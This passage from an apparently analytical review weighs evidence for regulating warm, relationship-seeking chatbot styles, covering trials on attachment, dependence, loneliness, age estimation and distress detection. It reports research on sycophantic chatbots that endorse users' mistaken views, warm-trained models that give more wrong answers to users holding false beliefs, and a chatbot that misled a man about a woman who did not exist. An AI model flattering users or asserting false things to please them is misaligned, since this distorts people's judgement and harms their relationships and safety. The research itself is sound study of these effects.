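Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at the moderately friendly setting of +0.5. The friendliest version put some people off, perhaps because a machine that claims a life history seems false. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking than older ones, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.28, closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the one that put some people off. A rule against only the most extravagant displays of affection would still allow the moderately friendly style, and might push developers towards it.

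Memory of past conversations had no detectable effect on most outcomes. Participants noticed the feature, rating the AI's apparent memory at 83.6 points with it and 33.0 without. They also saw a model with memory as slightly more of a friend. But memory did not change how appealing they found the AI or how they felt after a month. Friendly models without memory still seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones. This is some evidence against treating memory as the main cause of attachment, although a few weeks of summarised short chats are a poor approximation of years of conversation with a companion chatbot.

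### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's "liking" and "wanting" changed over the month. Liking combined the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting was the weekly measure of separation distress. In 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependence, meaning continued wanting or use of a chatbot despite declining enjoyment or benefit.

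They then calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to show a bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

The answer was 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI, so the shares differed by 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. The table below gives approximate shares, calculated from the researchers' published odds ratios.

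| Comparison | Share with the pattern | Number needed to harm | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI against cold AI | 25% against 21% | 23 | about 43,000 |
| Emotional topics against political topics | 25% against 21% | 23 | about 43,000 |
| Friendly AI and emotional topics against cold AI and political topics | 27% against 18% | 11 | about 91,000 |

If a million people like those in the trial talked to a cold model for a month, about 210,000 would show the pattern. With a friendly model, about 43,000 more would. Replacing the friendly persona with the cold one would therefore prevent about one in six cases.

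The estimate is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.025 on a one-sided test, which corresponds to a 95% interval from roughly zero to 87,000 extra people per million. The estimate for the combined comparison is more certain, at very roughly 30,000 to 150,000.

The one-in-11 figure reflects a change in topic as well as persona, so it does not measure the effect of a warm persona on people who are discussing their feelings. Adding the separate effects of the two changes gives 1/23 + 1/23, or about one in 11.5, almost exactly the combined result. Persona and topic each seem to contribute about half, with no sign that one makes the other worse. A rule about style could affect only the persona's half, unless it also discouraged people from raising personal problems with a chatbot.

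All of these numbers compare friendly chatbots with relationship-avoiding ones, not with ordinary chatbots, human friends or no chatbot at all. Participants were classified as harmed based on the direction of two trends, without a clinical examination, so someone who became slightly sadder about the ending and slightly less keen on the conversations could count. "Harm" here therefore doesn't mean illness. Ratings of the friendly models also had more room to decline because people liked them more to begin with, and even in the last session participants found them more engaging than the cold ones.

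### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe another four-week randomised trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

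In the revised version of the paper, these assignments had no significant effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version reported some differences between voice and text, so older accounts of the trial can be misleading. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever chatbot they were assigned. But they chose how much to use it, so this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

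In both trials, a month with a more engaging chatbot made little difference to the average user's wellbeing. Their results on attachment seem to conflict, but they are hard to compare. Fang and colleagues tested a lively voice, whereas Kirk and colleagues tested a model that claims feelings and discloses a past. Fang and colleagues also spread half as many participants over nine combinations of voice and topic, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kirk and colleagues found.

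### Sycophantic advice

If warmth and agreement come together, it matters which of them changes people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated the two in one of their three experiments (2,405 participants in total). They asked 804 people to imagine being in a personal dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person then read an AI reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault, with both kinds of reply written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

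People who read a supportive reply felt about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 1.4 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether the reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either result. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the tone is unlikely to remedy this.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version again left them more convinced that they were right (by 1 point) and less willing to repair the relationship (by half a point). They also trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects were smaller than in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people already knew the other person and had had time to form a view.

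These experiments compare agreement with outright disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people responding well to criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot as the comparison. In their main trial, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and format.

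At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice. The researchers' analysis suggests that this narrowing gap between the chatbot and people partly explains the lower satisfaction. Participants may have found their friends less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that always agreed.

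The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory. They also chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the trial probably shows more sycophancy than ordinary use would. The trial separates agreement from tone well but imperfectly, because a second model removed any validating language left in the neutral chatbot's replies, and such language is part of what makes a reply sound warm.

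These studies suggest that sycophancy affects people's judgement mainly through what the chatbot endorses. A cold reply endorsing someone's decision to cut off a friend does about as much damage as a friendly one. Much of sycophancy is therefore content under the definition of style used here, and a rule about warmth alone would not address it. Warmth may still matter over a longer period, since attachment seems to need repeated contact. Cheng and colleagues tested tone with a single reply. In Kirk and colleagues' second trial, 1,506 people had only one session, and a friendly persona had no effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later.

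### The trade-off between warmth and accuracy

Developers who train a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. In the warmth-training study described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues found that errors on plain questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract mentions a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average was below 10 on all four sets of questions, so those figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model and question. The 7.4-point average is the better guide to what warmth training does on average, and it is still large, a relative increase in errors of about 60%.

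The problem was worse when users stated a false belief. When a user asked a question and added, for example, that they thought the capital of France was London, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark. The loss of accuracy was smaller, at 5.2 points, when users expressed admiration for the model.

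Warmth training left the models' general abilities mostly intact. They did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the gap. They seem instead to have become less likely to give a correct answer when it was unwelcome. Kirk and colleagues' model fits this explanation, since it also became more sycophantic as it became friendlier, while most of its other test results held up.

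A developer who runs only the usual tests could therefore release a warm model without noticing the problem. That supports testing before release more than a ban on warmth, because the trade-off may not be inevitable. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fairly simple training method on models that are now old, and they suggest adding examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. The study had no users, so it shows how warmth changes the answers but not how many people act on the wrong ones.

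### What people gain from warm chatbots

The strongest clinical evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College in the United States. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among users, clearly more than in the waiting group. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

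Attachment may therefore be part of what helps in treatment. But the comparison group had no chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Therabot's warm manner rather than from its exercises, its constant availability or the research team's attention. The trial does support access to a carefully built product.

Studies of loneliness have produced less consistent results. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. This relief is a benefit even if it doesn't last. Part of it may come from having a conversation, regardless of the chatbot's style.

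In a two-week trial, by contrast, a supportive chatbot did not reduce loneliness. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, talk to a caring chatbot called Sam or write one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, though.

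Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners but did not relieve loneliness more than they did, which suggests that warm language isn't what relieves it. This is only weak evidence about style, because the trial changed the partner as well as the language. Li, the study's lead author, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, which a chatbot doesn't allow. Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have plenty of company available and that chatbot companions might do more for isolated older people.

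*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger experiment by the research network CESifo, which followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier. This needn't contradict the finding on momentary relief, because a conversation can make someone feel better for an evening and still take up time they would otherwise have spent with friends.

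A longer study also linked companion chatbots to worse wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but with 63% of the sample missing, no correction can be relied on to remove the bias. People may also turn to a companion because their friendships are already failing. *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026), an ICT&health article on a Stanford study of the same service, reports that the problem may be greatest for people with few social contacts.

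Most of this research compares a product with something else, or heavy users with light ones. It can help decide whether lonely people should use companion chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the same chatbot would do more or less good if it claimed no feelings. Kirk and colleagues provide the best estimate of what people would lose if chatbots were less friendly. Right after a conversation, people who had talked to a friendly model felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to a cold one, and this advantage shrank over the month. They also liked the friendly model more, but didn't find it more helpful.

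The average adult, then, would lose a little pleasure, but patients could lose much more. A depressed person might stop using a therapy chatbot that sounded impersonal, and would then get no benefit from its exercises. Heinz and colleagues did not test a colder version of Therabot, so their trial can't show how much of the improvement depended on its warmth.

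## Who counts as a vulnerable user

Premise 3 claims that a regulator can identify the people whom a style harms, and that those people cannot easily protect themselves. Both claims depend on what makes someone vulnerable. The group definition covers minors, elderly people, people with a psychiatric diagnosis and other such groups. Under the state definition, vulnerability is temporary, and grief, mania or isolation can cause it in almost anyone. Under the interaction definition, the conversations themselves can make someone vulnerable, even if they were doing well at the start.

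Four hypothetical users show where the definitions differ. A contented 16-year-old uses a chatbot for homework and jokes. A healthy adult has moved to a new city and is lonely. Another adult is entering a manic episode, sleeping little and full of grand plans. A calm user with plenty of friends has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months and now rarely calls those friends.

| Person | Vulnerable by group? | Vulnerable by state? | Vulnerable by interaction? |
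|---|---|---|---|
| Contented 16-year-old | Yes | No | Only if age itself counts as a warning sign |
| Lonely but healthy adult | Not unless the list includes isolated people | Yes | Only if the chatbot starts to replace other people |
| Adult entering a manic episode | Only with a diagnosis that the provider knows about | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot encourages the grand plans |
| Calm user drawn in over months | No | No | Yes |

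### Groups, states and interactions

The group definition is the easiest to write into law and the only one that straightforwardly covers the 16-year-old. But Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, object that a list of vulnerable groups never ends. Bereaved people, carers and refugees each have a good claim to join minors and people with diagnoses on it. The groups also overlap, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If regulators apply the strictest relevant rule to each person, people in several groups get the most restrictions, whether or not they want them.

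The state definition works better for adults. Finnish researchers interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship (Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*). None of these conditions is permanent, and a check at sign-up would miss most of them.

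However, the state definition treats the lonely adult and the manic adult alike, although only the manic adult clearly fits the second half of premise 3. Lonely people generally know that they are lonely and can decide whether a chatbot helps, while people with mania often can't tell that anything is wrong. A rule that protects both in the same way would override the lonely adult's sound judgement.

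Xu and colleagues defend a version of the interaction definition. They want rules to apply to "vulnerability situations", which combine the user's condition, the topic of conversation, the pattern the relationship is taking, and product features such as memory and constant availability. The calm user's condition was fine at the start. The trouble came from the other three factors, as the conversation became more personal, the chatbot took the place of friends, and it was always available.

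Attachment that builds up over many conversations gives the best support for the claim that users can't protect themselves. None of the conversations looks harmful, and Xu and colleagues argue that the user experiences the attachment as things going well. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, whose participants weren't selected for vulnerability, a friendly persona increased attachment without measurably lowering wellbeing. The trial is therefore better evidence that interaction creates attachment than that it creates vulnerability to serious harm.

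The interaction definition weakens the whole argument. If people count as vulnerable when they are in a situation where a given style is likely to do harm, then it is true by definition that the harm falls on vulnerable people. Premise 3 was supposed to help a regulator identify those people before the harm occurs, but under this definition, whoever watches the conversations has to identify them.

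Xu and colleagues also accept that their approach can't handle the 16-year-old unless it also uses the group definition. They worry that minors could learn what a relationship is from thousands of ordinary conversations before they are able to question what they learn. No single conversation would contain a warning sign, so they would let age raise the level of protection from the start. Other evidence from the conversation could raise it further for users of any age. This argument about child development is plausible, but nobody has yet followed children for long enough to test it.

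### Who uses chatbots for company

Using chatbots for company is too common for a regulator to treat it as a sign of vulnerability. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so at least roughly four in five companion users had a close friend.

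Other surveys give different totals because they measure different things. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and about half of those were regular users. Only one in four young people trusted such companions "completely" or "quite a bit". In an Ipsos survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Larger shares found it easy to talk to friends (68%) or parents (61%).

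In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rule limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss many of the people who use AI for companionship.

### Who prefers a relational style

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked which young people like a chatbot that talks like a friend. They showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two written conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a project. In the relational version, the chatbot said it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it was kind but impersonal, and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Both versions encouraged the student to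 talk to the group again.

Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. The relational chatbot's share falls to about 60% if the 31 who wanted neither or weren't sure are included. The adolescents also felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64).

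Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but this is less certain than it sounds. The relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. That gap was wider than the one for trust, though it fell short of statistical significance in their analysis. Young users may well find a plainer style less helpful.

The most important finding for premise 3 is that adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. The researchers used scales on which the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The relational group scored 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for the transparent group. So the relational group was about as anxious as young people in general, while the transparent group, which had only about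 35 people, was less anxious than average. The relational group's family relationships were slightly worse than average, at 46.6. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

Most adolescents like warm chatbots, so that preference is a poor way to identify the vulnerable ones. The study also measured preferences after reading a short script, not dependence or any other harm. But its results suggest that if a relational style turns out to be harmful, adolescents with difficult home lives will probably be over-represented among those who seek it out.

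This is a problem for plans that rely on parents. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, a proposal from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have Congress require chatbots to use an impersonal style with everyone under 18 unless a verified guardian changes the setting. ARI points out that most people never change a default. But 53.4% of the parents in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the relational style for their own child, so many might turn it on. The adolescents who liked that style most also tended to have the weakest family relationships, so their parents are less likely to supervise them carefully.

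### Why loneliness doesn't settle the cause

The young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or something else may cause both, and the Gallup researchers said their data could not distinguish between these explanations. The third deserves more attention than it usually gets. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that the same survey linked young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. A teenager in an unsafe home might be lonely and talk to a chatbot without either causing the other.

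Following the same people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Increased chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, but they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Even a clear sequence would not prove cause. Someone who loses a job in March might talk to a chatbot more in April and feel isolated by June because of the job loss, not the chatbot.

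Random assignment removes this problem, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness between people who talked to a companion chatbot and a control group. The French experiment that Osmonbekov describes found that chatbot conversations increased loneliness, so the randomised evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study, people who most wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. This hints at who is susceptible, but the study did not randomly assign the desire to connect, so the same doubts about cause apply.

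National trends are even less useful. YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* found that loneliness fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while Australians increasingly used chatbots in personal ways. This doesn't show that chatbots reduced loneliness.

What a rule about chatbot style could achieve depends on why loneliness and companion chatbot use are linked. If loneliness drives people to companion chatbots, vulnerable users are already concentrated on those products, and a rule covering the products would reach them. If the chatbots cause the loneliness, a check at sign-up would miss these users because they would not be lonely yet. If hardship at home causes both, changing the chatbot's style would not address the main problem.

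### Sorting users by age

A provider that wants to treat minors differently can ask users their age, estimate it or check it against a document. Asking is simple, but users can easily lie, so since January 2026 OpenAI has also estimated the ages of ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, their pattern of use and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they discuss. When the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers.

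Adults whom OpenAI mistakes for minors can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI doesn't receive the picture. Adults who don't want OpenAI to guess their age must complete the same check, where it is available. Users either let OpenAI profile their behaviour or give another company their face or identity document. The burden on adults is one of the wider drawbacks of restriction, but teenagers lose privacy too.

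OpenAI's age-detection system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. At that rate, it would treat about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults, though the rate may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were also placed in the teenage version.

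Estimating age from a face is no more exact near the boundary. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that even the best systems tested in 2024 by NIST, the American standards agency, were wrong by three to five years on average for teenagers, so a 17-year-old could be taken for 20 or 14. A provider can catch more minors by requiring a document from everyone who looks under 25, for example, but then it has to collect documents from many adults.

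California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, requires businesses either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) points out that the law sets no acceptable error rate for these estimates. The paper also describes a practical problem for voice chatbots, which is that a model may give inconsistent answers when asked whether a speaker is a child and when asked for the speaker's age.

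Even perfect age assurance would identify only the 16-year-old among the four imaginary people, and it would not necessarily change how the chatbot talks to that teenager. Most of the protections OpenAI lists for teenagers concern content such as gore and extreme dieting. Only the limits on romantic and other role play clearly affect persona.

### Detecting people in distress

A provider has to look for signs in what people write to find an adult who is entering a manic episode. In September 2025, OpenAI was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that follows the company's safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

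A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such signs are. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change as its methods improve. The estimates also leave out people who don't reveal these signs in their conversations, such as someone planning suicide who never mentions it to ChatGPT.

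These small percentages make detection difficult. Suppose a good detector flags 90% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both figures are invented. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people.

| | Shows signs | Doesn't show signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
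| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people who show these signs. It also flags 1% of the people who don't, which is nearly 10,000 people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. At the 0.07% rate for psychosis and mania, about 6% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut false flags to about 1,000, and 57% of all flags would then be correct. But a stricter detector usually misses more real cases. If its sensitivity dropped to 60%, it would miss 600 people instead of 150. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

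False flags also accumulate. If the errors fell on users at random each week, the detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 41% of users at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably set it off repeatedly, such as crime novelists or nurses who ask about overdoses, so fewer users would be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged many times.

How much false flags matter depends on what a flag does. If the chatbot only responds more carefully and mentions a helpline, 10,000 false flags a week are tolerable for the sake of 1,350 correct ones, but they are not if each flag alerts a relative or the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's when it detects acute distress, and a mistake could expose something the teenager had chosen to keep private. Any detector also has to process everyone's conversations for signs of mental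 illness, including those of the 988,515 people it correctly does not flag.

It is also unclear what style a flagged user should get. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in serious difficulty, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. One of the company's own model replies, to a user who prefers AI to real people, encourages human contact but includes the words "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me". A rule against relationship-seeking behaviour might forbid claiming a feeling in this way.

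The calm user is the hardest to identify. A detector that reads one conversation at a time would detect nothing unusual, so the provider would have to compare conversations over months. But Xu and colleagues also want providers to infer as little as possible about users and to let every assessment expire, which conflicts with such long-term comparison. A provider could perhaps record patterns of use without labelling anyone as dependent, but the record would itself be sensitive. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems can't reliably do what their framework requires.

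### Protecting everyone or finding the few

A regulator can avoid sorting users by applying the same rule to everyone. That would cover adults in crisis who have no diagnosis, people whom a detector misses, and minors who pass for adults. A rule for minors alone would leave adults in a suicidal or manic crisis with whatever style the provider chooses.

A uniform restriction would take something away from most users to protect a few. Xu and colleagues object that a uniform ban on empathy would deprive isolated people of support and push some of them towards open-weight models that nobody supervises. They also argue that a cold response can itself do harm, for instance to someone whose distress comes from not being believed. They don't show how many people would switch to these models, so this part of the objection is still a prediction.

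Whether a regulator needs to identify vulnerable users seems to depend on the chatbot's style. A chatbot that tells people it alone understands them offers little they couldn't get from ordinary kindness, so a regulator could ban such claims for everyone without knowing who is vulnerable. But many users enjoy humour and a friendly tone, and some may benefit from them, so restricting those styles depends on premise 3. A regulator can identify minors, though with millions of errors. The adults most in need of protection are largely people who appear on no list, and a detector would wrongly flag many more people than it correctly identified.

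## What counts as harm from a way of speaking

According to premise 2, some of the changes a chatbot's style causes in people are harms. Regulators can't look for the people at risk until they decide what counts as harm. Physical injury obviously does. It is less clear whether growing attached to a machine counts, or hearing a lie that leaves nobody worse off.

Four invented cases help test the possible definitions. A widower talks every evening to a companion chatbot that plays an affectionate partner. He knows it is a program and is content. A patient with chest pain reads in a chatbot's reply that it is "definitely just a pulled muscle" and stays home, although her symptoms leave a real chance of heart disease. A teenager confides in a chatbot every night and feels better for it, but now sees her friends once a week instead of three times. A woman tells a chatbot that her dog has died,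 gets an accurate but impersonal paragraph about cremation, and closes the window in tears.

| Does it count as harm? | Widower | Patient | Teenager | Dog owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury or clinical illness | No | Only if the pain was serious | No | Only if her grief becomes an illness |
| Lower wellbeing than otherwise | Only if he would have found better company | Only if the pain was serious | Not so far | Yes, briefly |
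| Dependence | Not while he enjoys it | No | Not while it helps her | No |
| False belief | No | Yes | No | No |
| Displaced relationships | Only if he would otherwise see more people | No | Yes | No |
| Deception or manipulation | Only if he didn't agree to the pretence | Arguably, because the certainty was false | Only if the design plays on her feelings to keep her talking | No |

### Six definitions and what they miss

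Few people dispute that injury and illness are harms, but if regulators count nothing else, their judgment of a message will depend partly on luck. In the patient's case, the same chatbot response would count as harmless if she had a pulled muscle and gravely harmful if she had a heart attack. Regulators therefore have to judge the risk that a message creates. Counting only injury and illness would also lead them to recognise harm late. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people as less obvious harms that may precede a crisis, even when no message looks unsafe.

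On a broader definition, a way of speaking is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. This works well for the widower, because whether he is harmed depends on whether he would otherwise be alone at home or singing in a choir. But it also counts the dog owner's tears as harm, along with the disappointment of someone who is correctly told that their business plan will fail. A cold style can therefore do harm too. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable change in wellbeing after a month, so a warm style has not been shown to harm the average user.

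Users' own satisfaction is a poor measure of whether they are worse off. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe potential for such effects. Yet some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

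The widower isn't dependent in the sense used here, because his enjoyment hasn't declined, but other definitions might include him. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma is developing a questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether people would rather talk to a chatbot than to family or friends, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* Sarma adds that no single warning sign is necessarily a problem. In a viewpoint article, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest treating intensive use as a possible behavioural addiction, but they don't test the idea.

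This definition is useful when answers that are harmless individually add up to harm. A colleague of Sarma's has a patient who worries about her health and describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each reply is suitably calm and tells her which symptoms would justify calling a doctor, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse. Rewording the replies would probably do little for her, because the problem is how often she asks. The definition can also include too much. Someone who enjoys a therapy chatbot's exercises less than they used to, but keeps doing them because they still work, isn't harmed.

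Defining harm as false belief best fits the case of the patient with chest pain, because the chatbot misled her whether or not her heart was healthy. This definition can also cover unjustified confidence. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Taken literally, however, the definition covers even trivial errors, so a regulator would have to limit it to beliefs that people act on at some risk. It also misses someone who has the facts right but lets a chatbot decide what matters to them, which is why Sharma and colleagues include value judgements and actions.

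The open letter in *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), which about 1,200 people had signed, is mainly concerned with displaced relationships. It argues that companions displace care, and that children then practise friendship with machines that never challenge them. It cites surveys and news reports, not trials. The letter is about users like the teenager, but losing evenings with her friends harms her only if those evenings were good for her. If her friends were bullying her, she may be better off. Exam revision and competitive swimming also take time away from friends, and most people don't call that harm.

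Deception differs from the other five definitions of harm because it doesn't require anyone to end up worse off. Many people would object to a company whose chatbot told lonely customers it had missed them, even if the message cheered them up, just as they would object to a doctor who told comforting lies. A regulator who relies on this definition only has to show that a claim was false and likely to mislead. But people can agree to a pretence, and a chatbot's "I love you" deceives the widower no more than a play would. Thongbue Wongbandue had not agreed to a pretence. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* recounts that, after talking to a chatbot, he left his home in New Jersey to meet a woman in New York who didn't exist.

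Regulators can define harm differently for each rule. They can base a rule about confident tones on risky false beliefs, and a rule about chatbots that claim to have feelings on deception. General warmth is harder to condemn because the case against it rests mostly on dependence and displaced relationships, and to call either one a harm, a regulator must judge how other people ought to live.

### Separating style from content and circumstances

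Suppose the patient did have a heart attack. The chatbot gave her wrong information in a certain tone, and she may always have avoided doctors. Blaming the tone requires knowing what she would have done if the chatbot had written "it may be a pulled muscle", which nobody can observe for one person. Researchers can estimate the effect of tone across a group by giving similar people the same information in randomly chosen styles. Park and colleagues did this to measure whether people notice errors, and Cheng and colleagues to measure willingness to apologise, but nobody has done it for a severe outcome.

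Researchers have studied delusions more closely than any other severe outcome. Delusions are fixed beliefs that people keep despite contrary evidence, and they can be a symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Commentators often blame sycophancy for delusions in chatbot users, but sycophancy can mean flattering people, telling them falsehoods or picking out convenient facts.

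Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of falsehood. A perfectly rational user starts out undecided on a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot finds two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user updates their belief. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it, so a misleading piece multiplies the user's odds on the false belief by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of something false after receiving 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, because 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

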